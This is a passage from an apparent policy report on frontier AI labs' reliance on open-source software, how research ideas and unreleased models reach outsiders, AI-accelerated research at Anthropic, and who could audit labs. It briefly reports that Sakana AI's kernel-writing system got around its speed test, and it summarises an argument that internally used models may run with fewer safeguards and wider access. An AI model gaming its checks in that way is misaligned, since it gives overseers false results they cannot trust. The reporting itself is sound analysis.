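A chip maker's contributor had about a 9.9 per cent chance of making a change in any month before the handover and a 20.2 per cent chance afterwards. Yue and Nagle call this a 47.1 per cent increase, but the figures in their regression imply that the chance roughly doubled. At the other companies it fell from 12.0 to 10.7 per cent, which could easily be noise. ChatGPT came out soon after the handover and increased interest in AI, so Yue and Nagle also looked at TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. Chip makers did not increase their work there, so ChatGPT is an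 unlikely explanation.

Their explanation is that chip makers had feared wasting their effort. A company might spend a year making PyTorch run well on its chips, only for Meta to drop support for them. App developers had less to lose, since they could use PyTorch whichever chips it supported. This explanation fits the data well, though Nvidia, which had already been contributing for years, did not start contributing more.

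The overall effect was smaller than the publicity suggested. After the handover, outside companies as a group contributed more and Meta contributed less, but neither change was statistically significant. Giving up control of a project may attract outside contributions while making the original owner less willing to contribute.

OpenAI contributed very little to PyTorch. Yue and Nagle identified five OpenAI contributors, who made 41 changes between them over three and a half years. Nvidia's employees made 4,028 and Meta's made 52,851. OpenAI had announced in January 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, so it relied on the software throughout. The count may miss engineers who used a private email address and didn't name their employer. But at least for PyTorch, OpenAI looks a lot like the silent reader described earlier.

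Mostly the same companies support PyTorch's shared testing. The PyTorch Foundation credits Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia with critical contributions of engineers, hardware and expertise. It does not list OpenAI or Anthropic.

### DeepSeek's inference engine

In April 2025 DeepSeek gave an unusually frank account of how it had decided what to share. A few weeks earlier it had published several of its libraries, and outsiders had responded with bug fixes and offers to work together. It now wanted to give back more. It explained that its training software relied on PyTorch and that its inference engine had grown out of vLLM. It had considered publishing the whole engine but decided against it for three reasons:

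- **Divergence.** The engine came from a fork of vLLM that was more than a year old. DeepSeek had altered it so heavily for its own models that other people would have found it hard to extend.
- **Internal dependencies.** The engine relied on DeepSeek's private systems, including the tools that manage its clusters. Nobody else could have run it without large changes.
- **Limited staff.** DeepSeek described itself as a small research team focused on better models, without the time to maintain a large public project.

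So DeepSeek chose to publish only parts. It would turn reusable features into separate libraries and share other improvements, and details of how they worked, with existing open-source projects. It also promised to work with those projects before releasing new models, so that people could run the models well from the first day. That policy helps explain why signs of V4 appeared in public code three months early.

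DeepSeek did not mention secrecy as a reason, and its explanation is believable because it had already released its best models along with detailed reports on how it made them. It resembles the hypothetical lab whose rivals were a month from finding the same trick, where tidying up the code would take more work than outsiders' help was worth. However, a company with something to hide could give the same reasons, and outsiders would have to see the engine to check them.

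The account is also good evidence that a lab can easily move away from a shared upstream project. DeepSeek copied vLLM, and in little more than a year a small team changed it so much that the company no longer thought it practical to publish its version. They did this while also developing some of the best open-weight models.

### Google's private systems and OpenAI's Triton

Google has often built tools for itself years before outsiders had anything similar. In 2004 its engineers published a paper on MapReduce, their method for splitting a large calculation among thousands of ordinary computers, but Google kept the program private. Outside programmers used that paper and an earlier one on Google's file system to write an open version, Hadoop, which appeared in 2006. Many other companies came to depend on Hadoop. By 2014 Google hardly used MapReduce any more, according to a senior engineer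 there.

Google released code as well as ideas for its later tools. Its engineers wrote Kubernetes as a new program, using what they had learned from Borg, the system that runs Google's data centres. Google released Kubernetes in 2014 but kept Borg private. According to Osborne and colleagues, Google Brain, one of the company's AI groups, began the work behind TensorFlow in 2011, and Google released it in 2015. Google reportedly hoped that the release would increase adoption, bring improvements from outsiders and help with recruitment.

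A private tool can therefore be several years ahead of its public equivalent. Its owner won't necessarily have better products for that long, because rivals may reach the same result in another way. TensorFlow had a four-year private start and Google's backing, but most AI researchers preferred PyTorch within a few years of its release in 2016.

OpenAI's Triton is an example of a general tool worth sharing. Philippe Tillet began it as a graduate student at Harvard and continued it at OpenAI, which released version 1.0 in July 2021. Triton lets researchers write fast kernels in a Python-like language without learning the details of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI said in its announcement that a Triton program of under 25 lines could multiply matrices about as fast as Nvidia's own library.

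OpenAI revealed very little about its own kernels by publishing Triton, the language it writes them in, and it has benefited a lot from other people's work on the language. In 2023 PyTorch's developers released a compiler that produces Triton code for GPUs, so a great many PyTorch users now test Triton in the course of their own work. Engineers at AMD and Intel have made Triton work on their companies' chips, which makes it easier for OpenAI to buy from someone other than Nvidia. Yue and Nagle's count of changes to PyTorch leaves out Triton, so OpenAI contributes more to open source than its 41 changes suggest.

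### Buying the company that makes the tool

A lab that depends on an open-source tool can also buy the company behind it. Anthropic did this in December 2025 with Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. Claude Code runs on Bun. The company behind Bun had raised $26 million but had no revenue, so Anthropic had reason to worry about who would maintain the tool in five years. Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source under the permissive MIT licence.

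It has kept that promise, and outside users have done fairly well. Monthly downloads rose from over 7 million when Anthropic bought Bun to over 22 million by July 2026. But Anthropic's needs now come first. In the spring of 2026, Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. heise's *AI Porting* reports that when outsiders noticed the experiment, Sumner told them on 5 May that the team had not committed to a rewrite and would very likely throw the code away. Nine days later, the Rust version became the main one. Techzine's *Bun switches from Zig to Rust with Claude's help* describes strong criticism from Zig programmers.

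Anthropic also used the new version before most other people did, adding it to Claude Code on 17 June. In July Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found Bun 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code, although the latest stable public release was still 1.3.14. Other users could install a test version, but Willison later recorded that the stable release did not arrive until 20 August. Anthropic had a head start of about two months, but the code was public throughout.

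In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, which makes several popular tools for Python programmers, including the package installer uv, its best known. Both companies said OpenAI would keep supporting the tools after the deal closed. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, notes that OpenAI has only a short record of maintaining open-source projects it has bought, but that in the worst case the permissive licence lets users fork the tools and carry on. A rival lab that uses uv would get its updates from OpenAI, so it might want to read them carefully or keep its own fork.

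OpenAI's purchase of Neptune ended a service that outside users relied on. Neptune made software for tracking a model's training and ran it on its own computers for many customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used Neptune's tools for more than a year and planned to keep them for itself. Neptune closed the hosted service on 5 March 2026, after a three-month transition, and its customers had to export their records and find another supplier. Because they depended on Neptune to run the software, they could not keep using an old copy, as users of Bun or uv could.

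OpenAI's purchase of Neptune also matters for secrecy. According to OpenAI, Neptune had helped it build tools to compare thousands of training runs and examine each layer of a model. The information in such tools is far closer to a lab's secrets than anything PyTorch's maintainers can see. Neptune also offered a version that customers could run on their own machines, so its staff may never have seen OpenAI's results. Still, a supplier like Neptune was more likely than other software suppliers to notice that a new model was turning out remarkably well.

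### Having AI write the replacement

The calculations so far assume that people write and maintain the code. AI has made that work much cheaper, and the best-documented case is the translation of Bun from Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once, translated 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do it by hand, and that in practice the team would never have attempted that.

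Assuming an engineer costs $400,000 a year, those three engineers would have cost $1.2 million, about seven times as much as Claude. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he has some interest in making Claude look good. The figure for Claude also leaves out his own time and any work after the merge. But even if the saving was half as large, finishing in 11 days instead of a year would be a large change.

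Bun was unusually well suited to translation, though. The team already had tests that make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. Claude could also compare every new file with an old one that worked. Sumner first spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before moving on to the other 1,400 or so. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the new code and two others, which had not seen its reasoning, looked for mistakes.

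The team found and fixed 19 bugs that those tests had missed, all in things that had worked in the old version. Some came from lines of code that looked almost identical in the two languages but behaved differently. After the merge, the team did 11 rounds of security review. It also set up programs that continuously feed Bun strange input, which led to about 15 more fixes. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs that the old one had.

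A compiler is a harder test, because Claude had to write it from scratch. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude had written a C compiler for about $20,000. It had roughly 100,000 lines and could compile Linux, but the programs it produced ran slower than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's speed improvements turned off. Carlini also used GCC to track down the new compiler's faults, so the project still depended on the existing public tool. A frontier lab that used such a slow compiler would lose far more in chip time than it saved on programmers.

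Kernels may suit AI best, since they are short and a computer can check both their output and their speed. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and improve programs, had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster. This cut total training time by 1 per cent, a useful saving on such an expensive run. But automatic checks can be fooled. Earlier that year the Japanese company Sakana AI announced very large speed-ups from AI-written kernels, then admitted that its system had found a way around the test. An intermittent fault like the one in XLA would also pass many simple tests.

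AI probably helps secrecy more by making private forks easier to maintain than by making public tools easier to replace, because a lab can keep using any public tool it has already copied. The lab in the earlier example, which needed ten engineers to keep its heavily altered fork up to date, would need only one if AI could handle nine out of ten conflicts with the public version. It would have much less reason to send its changes upstream, so outsiders would see even less of its work. It would still miss faults that thousands of other users would find, though it could search for some of them automatically, as Bun's team does.

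Unlike DeepSeek's FlashMLA code, the Bun rewrite showed outsiders something about a model's abilities, because the model had written the code. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and the public record shows 6,502 changes in 11 days. One online discussion had 302 comments by 5 May, when the code did not yet work. Anthropic could have had Claude do the same work in a private fork, where outsiders would not have seen it.

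## Research ideas and unreleased models: how long a lab can stay ahead

When Claude rewrote Bun, Anthropic was using a model that was not yet on sale. How long such an advantage lasts depends on how quickly the ideas behind a model reach other labs and how long a lab can use the model before outsiders learn what it can do.

### How ideas get from one lab to another

Papers are the oldest way for research ideas to spread between labs. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer in enough detail for others to build one, and OpenAI based its first GPT model on it the following year. At conferences, researchers also hear what the papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed.

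Researchers who move between labs carry more knowledge with them than published papers do. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence group. California, where several of the leading labs are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who change jobs must leave code and data behind, but they will remember which approaches wasted months of work.

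A lab that releases an open-weight model also reveals the model's design. Engineers elsewhere can count the layers, see how it uses memory and copy whatever looks useful.

Labs can also learn from a rival's model without seeing inside it. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. DistilBERT's developers had the stronger model itself, but a rival can collect answers as an ordinary customer. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 training a small Meta model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from developing competing models this way, and in January 2025 the company said it had evidence that DeepSeek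 had done so.

A lab can distill a rival's model only if the rival lets somebody outside the company use it. If the rival keeps its best model internal, other labs have to rely on what they read, what they hear and whom they hire.

A lab can sometimes reproduce a rival's advance after learning only that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, along with a paper explaining how to train such a model. OpenAI had been working on the idea for much longer. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on an internal project called Q*, which by most accounts led to o1. So about 14 months passed between the first public hint and a published training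 method.

A rumour in 2026 had a much faster effect. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on problems about the equations of fluid flow. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. By 1 September OpenAI had heard that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions with a $1 million prize for each. It set its own unreleased model to work on all those still open. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, the agents had a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down.

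What else reached OpenAI is disputed. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had typed into Codex. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but says he got no answer about training. OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Even by OpenAI's account, news of a breakthrough spread from one lab's circle to another in 17 days and was enough to make the second lab start looking. A lab with a weaker model would have gained much less from the same news.

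### What labs have stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and listed the sources of its training text. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out both, along with the hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Google kept publishing for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

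By 2026 a leading lab would write at length about a model but say little about how it was made. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, is more than 240 pages long. It covers tests of the model's coding, honesty, handling of dangerous requests and apparent moods. It describes the training data in a few sentences, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated, and gives no quantities.

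These long documents matter more than the missing recipe to outsiders who want to know what a model can do, but the lab decides when to publish them. The test results give little help to rivals, who want the recipe.

In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This suggests that Anthropic thinks it has methods its rivals lack, though a cautious company might make the same cuts without being sure.

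### What 809 released models show about private methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure from outside the labs how much such methods help. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated each model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

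They then fitted an equation that splits each score into parts:

*log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder*

Log-odds rescale a percentage so that gains near the top count for more. A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0 and 69 per cent has about 0.79, so the equation implies that ten times the compute would take a model from 50 to 69 per cent, after a correction for lucky guesses. "Period" measures how much better models got over time at the same compute, whoever made them. "Developer" measures how much better one company's models are than those of small developers. The remainder is whatever else sets an individual model apart.

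Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69 relative to the first, which ended in September 2023. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times more compute than one in the last period to get the same score, which is the figure used earlier for public progress. The same calculation makes DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficient as a small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times.

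Developers therefore differ. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, the developer explains 14 per cent or more, depending on which models are included, and 47 per cent is unexplained. But the pattern at the frontier is very different from the pattern below it, as two comparisons show. One follows the best model available, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other follows the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent.

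| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15 per cent: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times the training compute of Llama 2, which by itself would more than account for the improvement. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute explains 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier. Among small models, developers got the same score with a fiftieth of the compute, and private methods contributed slightly more to this than shared progress did.

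Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. This supports part of the case against secret leaps, since a lab would find it hard to hide a 5,000-fold increase in computing. But the finding covers two years of growth, whereas a lead is the gap between two labs at one moment. Rivals at the frontier may have similar amounts of compute, in which case compute explains little of the gap between them, even if it explains much of the progress both have made.

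Suppose one of two equally equipped labs has private methods that double its efficiency. In the equation, this has the same effect as doubling its compute. It adds 0.24 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 80 per cent to nearly 84. The lead on the test is modest, but the rival would have to double its training compute to close it.

### What the study cannot show

The estimates are least certain for the labs that matter most here. The estimated effects for OpenAI and Anthropic imply roughly ten and nine times the efficiency of a small developer, but the standard errors are almost as large as the effects, so the true advantage could be very large or zero. The data appear to include only a handful of models from each company. Because closed labs no longer publish model sizes or token counts, Mertens and colleagues had to use an outside website's estimates for many of the best models.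 When they excluded those models, compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

Part of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage may come from distilling stronger models rather than from a private method. Its best-known small models, the Phi series, were trained largely on text generated by larger models, some of them OpenAI's. The study's equation includes the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train the larger ones, so a company that distils a stronger model will look very efficient.

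The term "shared" has a similar problem, because the period effect includes any improvement common to most developers, whether they read about it or each found it separately and kept it secret. The effect was 0.70 in the middle period, late 2023 to mid-2024, and 0.69 in the last period, so all of the measured shared progress had happened by the middle period. This is consistent with labs having stopped sharing their best work, but the margins of error are wide enough that real progress could have continued undetected.

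The developer effect is an average over two and a half years, so if a lab found something important in the last few months of that period, the equation would mostly assign the gain to an individual model. The differences between individual models are large. At the main developers, a model near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom, though some of that gap comes from specialisation and luck.

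The study's biggest gap is that it covers only non-reasoning models released by March 2025, because nobody had good figures for the extra computing that reasoning models do. Most leading models are now reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues found that frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale when they added ten reasoning models to the analysis. The study also could not include models that labs never released. Repeating the analysis on a mathematics test gave similar results, though private methods mattered a little more.

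### Disputes about measuring progress

Other studies from 2026 differ on what such figures measure. Epoch AI reviewed estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls and found a range of 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess was 10-fold, with a likely range of 2 to 50. The 7.5-fold figure in the Mertens study covers about 20 months, which is roughly 3.5-fold a year. Epoch's guess would give more than 40-fold over the same 20 months.

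The dispute matters here because the two main explanations have different consequences for secrecy. One is that most of the improvement came from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. It compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent public project that matches it for $73. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software and 8 from better data. These are rough guesses by someone who says he has no experience of training language models.

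Nanochat's data is public, so better data doesn't have to be secret. But frontier labs spend billions of dollars on examples written by experts and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and they publish almost none of either. If most progress comes from data, a rival can read every paper and still miss most of that progress.

The other explanation is that a few old ideas become more valuable as labs use more compute. In an experiment Epoch describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that compute. A lab with a large cluster may therefore gain more from the same published paper than a lab with a small one. If so, even complete openness would not keep labs equally advanced.

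Epoch considers both explanations plausible but neither sufficient. It also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale alone can't easily explain. So the 80 to 90 per cent that Mertens and colleagues found for the period up to early 2025 may already be too high for frontier models in 2026.

### When outsiders learned of unreleased models

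If relying on shared ideas and suppliers kept labs from gaining secret leads, outsiders should have learned of strong new models soon after the labs began using them. The relevant dates are now known for several models.

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, which it had not done for any earlier model. It arranged the review because signs during training pointed to very strong abilities, so some staff knew of them before that date. Fortune (2026) reported the model's existence on 26 March after finding a draft announcement in a data store that Anthropic had left open to the public. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic had exposed close to 3,000 files. The company then confirmed that the model was the most capable it had built and that some customers were already trying it. It published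 the full test results on 7 April.

OpenAI has not said when it first used the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which OpenAI published on 8 September, calls the system an internal model. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, its recently launched public model.

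Two other cases are less informative. In June Anthropic announced a model in two forms. It says that the public form, Fable 5, blocks risky work in areas such as biology and hacking, while Mythos 5, which lacks those blocks, is for a few trusted partners. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Harrison Dupré (2026) does not name the version of Claude, so the announcement is not clear evidence of an unreleased model.

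| Model | First known use inside the lab | When outsiders learned, and from whom | Known delay | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Existence: 26 March, from Fortune. Test results: 7 April, from Anthropic | 30 days; 42 days | Selected partners |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | By 1 September 2026 | 8 September, from OpenAI | At least a week | OpenAI only, at the time |
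| Claude Mythos 5 | Not disclosed | 9 June 2026, from Anthropic | Unknown | Selected partners; the public got Fable 5 |
| Claude model behind the Riemann proof | Not disclosed | 20 November 2026, from Alpöge | Unknown | Version not named |

The known delays are short, and six weeks is a small secret lead compared with those in earlier technologies. Older delays were longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it seven months later, in March 2023. Before the announcement, Microsoft had already put the model into its Bing search engine without saying so.

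The list can't include models that no outsider has heard of. It shows that labs use models well ahead of the public ones for weeks or months, but it can't rule out longer secrets. In one case outsiders found out because a company had misconfigured a website, and in the others the lab or its employee chose to announce the model. No chip supplier or maintainer of public software revealed any of these models.

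OpenAI's case is perhaps the most troubling for anyone who relies on outside observation. OpenAI says its internal model showed a step change in performance. It revealed this a week later because it had a proof to announce. If it had not heard a rumour about a rival, it might not have tried the Millennium problems that week, and the public would have had no particular reason to suspect that such a model existed.

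### A model can be public while an ability is not

A model can be unreleased without being secret. After 7 April, Mythos Preview was unreleased, but anyone could read its scores, and government testers and other outside groups had tried it. Anthropic noted that it had never before published a system card for a model it was not putting on general sale.

Conversely, a company may sell a model whose most important ability customers cannot measure. For example, customers cannot measure how much a model speeds up research at the lab that made it, because doing so requires the lab's own records, staff and chips.

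In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

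A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic had made it an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later.

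Readers of the August report knew that the figure was large but below 2, and the private estimate was only slightly different, so this was hardly a hidden breakthrough. But Anthropic gave readers a firmer answer than it had reached internally, and no customer, supplier or rival could check it.

### How far behind the open models are

The lag between open-weight models and the best models is a rough measure of how long a capability stays exclusive once it is public. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In April 2026 DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind in reasoning. DeepSeek had a product to promote, but it had no obvious reason to admit to being behind at all.

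If these figures are right, a lab that released its best model and then stopped improving it would lose its lead within about half a year, even to developers with fewer chips. Those developers probably catch up partly through distillation, along with hiring, papers and independent discovery.

However, people measure this lag against models with public scores. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview on 24 February, but the public couldn't buy a model of the same class, Fable 5, until 9 June, three and a half months later. If an open model matched Fable 5 three to six months after that, the real delay since Anthropic first had the capability would be six and a half to nine and a half months. That is long enough for a lab to train another model, using the first to help.

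### Why a lab might keep its best model inside

Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2025 that labs would increasingly want to keep their best models for internal use. Skilled AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff. Once a model can do part of their work, the lab with the best model can improve its next one faster, and that next model can do the research even better. Stix and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all dynamic. Selling the model would let competitors use it and see what it can do, which gives the leading lab a reason to limit sales.

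They also warned that a model used internally may have fewer safeguards than the customer version and more access to the company's systems. They acknowledged that there was no public evidence of how carefully the companies checked such models.

Events since then support the first half of the argument better than the second. Labs do use their strongest models internally first, including for research. But Anthropic gave a different reason for withholding Mythos Preview, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Within a few months, it was selling a model of the same class. A lab that rents hundreds of thousands of chips needs customers to pay for them. It also can't be sure that its rivals will hold back, and if it withholds an excellent model while a competitor sells one nearly as good, it will lose business for no benefit.

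A lab seems more likely to delay its releases than to stop them completely. It would sell a strong model while its own researchers use a stronger one, then release the stronger one when the next is ready. Each model would become public within months, but the lab would always have a better one. The advantage this gives the lab depends on how much the unreleased model helps its researchers.

### When a lab's own AI does the research

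METR's study is the best evidence so far on that point. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay them.

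METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

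Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

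That attribution was new. In April, Anthropic had written that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend but were not due to AI doing research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

Forecasters took METR's findings very seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) work at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, or 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November 2026. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might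 contain errors.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than twice as much research work. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the two used to contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, improving methods two to three times as fast without more chips requires four to nine times as much research work, because the rate of improvement grows only with the square root of that work. Allowing for the easiest ideas running out, Cotra estimates that about ten times as much is needed. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up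 at about 12 times.

Cotra starts from METR's estimate, as do Lifland and colleagues, so the three sources do not independently confirm it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, and most of the evidence behind it remains private. Cotra's analysis and the one by Lifland and colleagues add an account of what follows if METR is right.

A lab that works twice as fast needs half as long to build the same lead. At double speed, the three and a half months between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the sale of Fable 5 would contain seven months of progress at the old rate. If leaks still take as long to reach rivals, they will describe work the lab has already improved on. This is a mild version of the very fast project that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

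Such a lab would need outside ideas less. In the earlier calculation, private ideas doubled a lab's efficiency once, while public work doubled it 2.9 times. If AI tripled the lab's private contribution to three doublings, its own ideas would multiply its efficiency by 8, slightly more than the 7.5 from everyone else's. It could then stop reading outside research and still keep level with an open rival. Anthropic could be approaching the self-sufficiency that Yudkowsky predicted and Hanson doubted, but METR's figures measure how fast its models improve, not how many of the ideas came from inside the company.

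A lab would still be foolish to ignore outside research, and AI may make that research more useful in one respect. When models can produce plausible ideas by the thousand, the slow and expensive part of research is testing them on large numbers of chips. A paper that reports a big experiment saves its readers from having to run it. Epoch AI regards the need for compute as one of the main reasons why automated research might not accelerate out of control, though it calls the evidence shaky. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

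Rivals also have AI researchers of their own, and can pay to use Anthropic's public models for some of the work, subject to its terms. If every leading lab speeds up by the same amount, none gains on the others, but they all move further ahead of the public. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that surpasses the best researchers, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would shorten a lab's lead over the Chinese government without revealing to anyone else that the lead had existed.

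## What power to audit this reliance gives, and to whom

METR could study Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read. To avoid such terms, an auditor must have either a legal right to see a lab's records or control over something the lab needs and would lose by refusing the audit.

| Who | What they may demand | What they may refuse | How a lab could respond |
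|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of public code | Nothing from a private user | Fixes, advice, a place upstream for the lab's changes | Keep its copy and hire engineers |
| Software foundations | Fees and good conduct from members, proper use of a project's name | Membership, a board seat, use of the name | Leave and keep the code |
| Chipmakers | Whatever a buyer will accept in a contract | New chips, closed software, repairs | Buy from others or design its own, slowly |
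| Cloud companies | Proof of identity, a stated purpose, obedience to rules on use | Access to the machines | Move to another provider or its own data centre |
| States | Records, tests and entry, where a law provides for them | Permission to sell, export or operate | Comply, sue, lobby or move abroad |

### What the licences allow

Maintainers have so little power because of the licences they chose. The copyright holders named in PyTorch's licence include Facebook, New York University and DeepMind, which is now part of Google's frontier lab. They let anyone use PyTorch, altered or not, provided that users include the copyright notice when they pass on source or compiled code and don't use the holders' names to promote a product without permission. A lab that trains a model with an altered PyTorch on its own machines passes nothing on, so it doesn't have to tell the holders about it.

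JAX and vLLM both have the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Under the terms in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), each contributor gives users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy the code and make their own versions. Only users who redistribute the software have to include the licence and mark the files they changed. A user can lose one right, the permission to use contributors' patents, by suing someone over a patent they claim the software infringes, which a lab can easily avoid doing. PyTorch's licence doesn't use the word "irrevocable", but it has no clause for revoking permission.

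The software comes "as is" under both licences, so maintainers can ignore a lab's questions and reject its changes. That would inconvenience the lab, occasionally seriously, but it wouldn't give anyone access to audit the lab.

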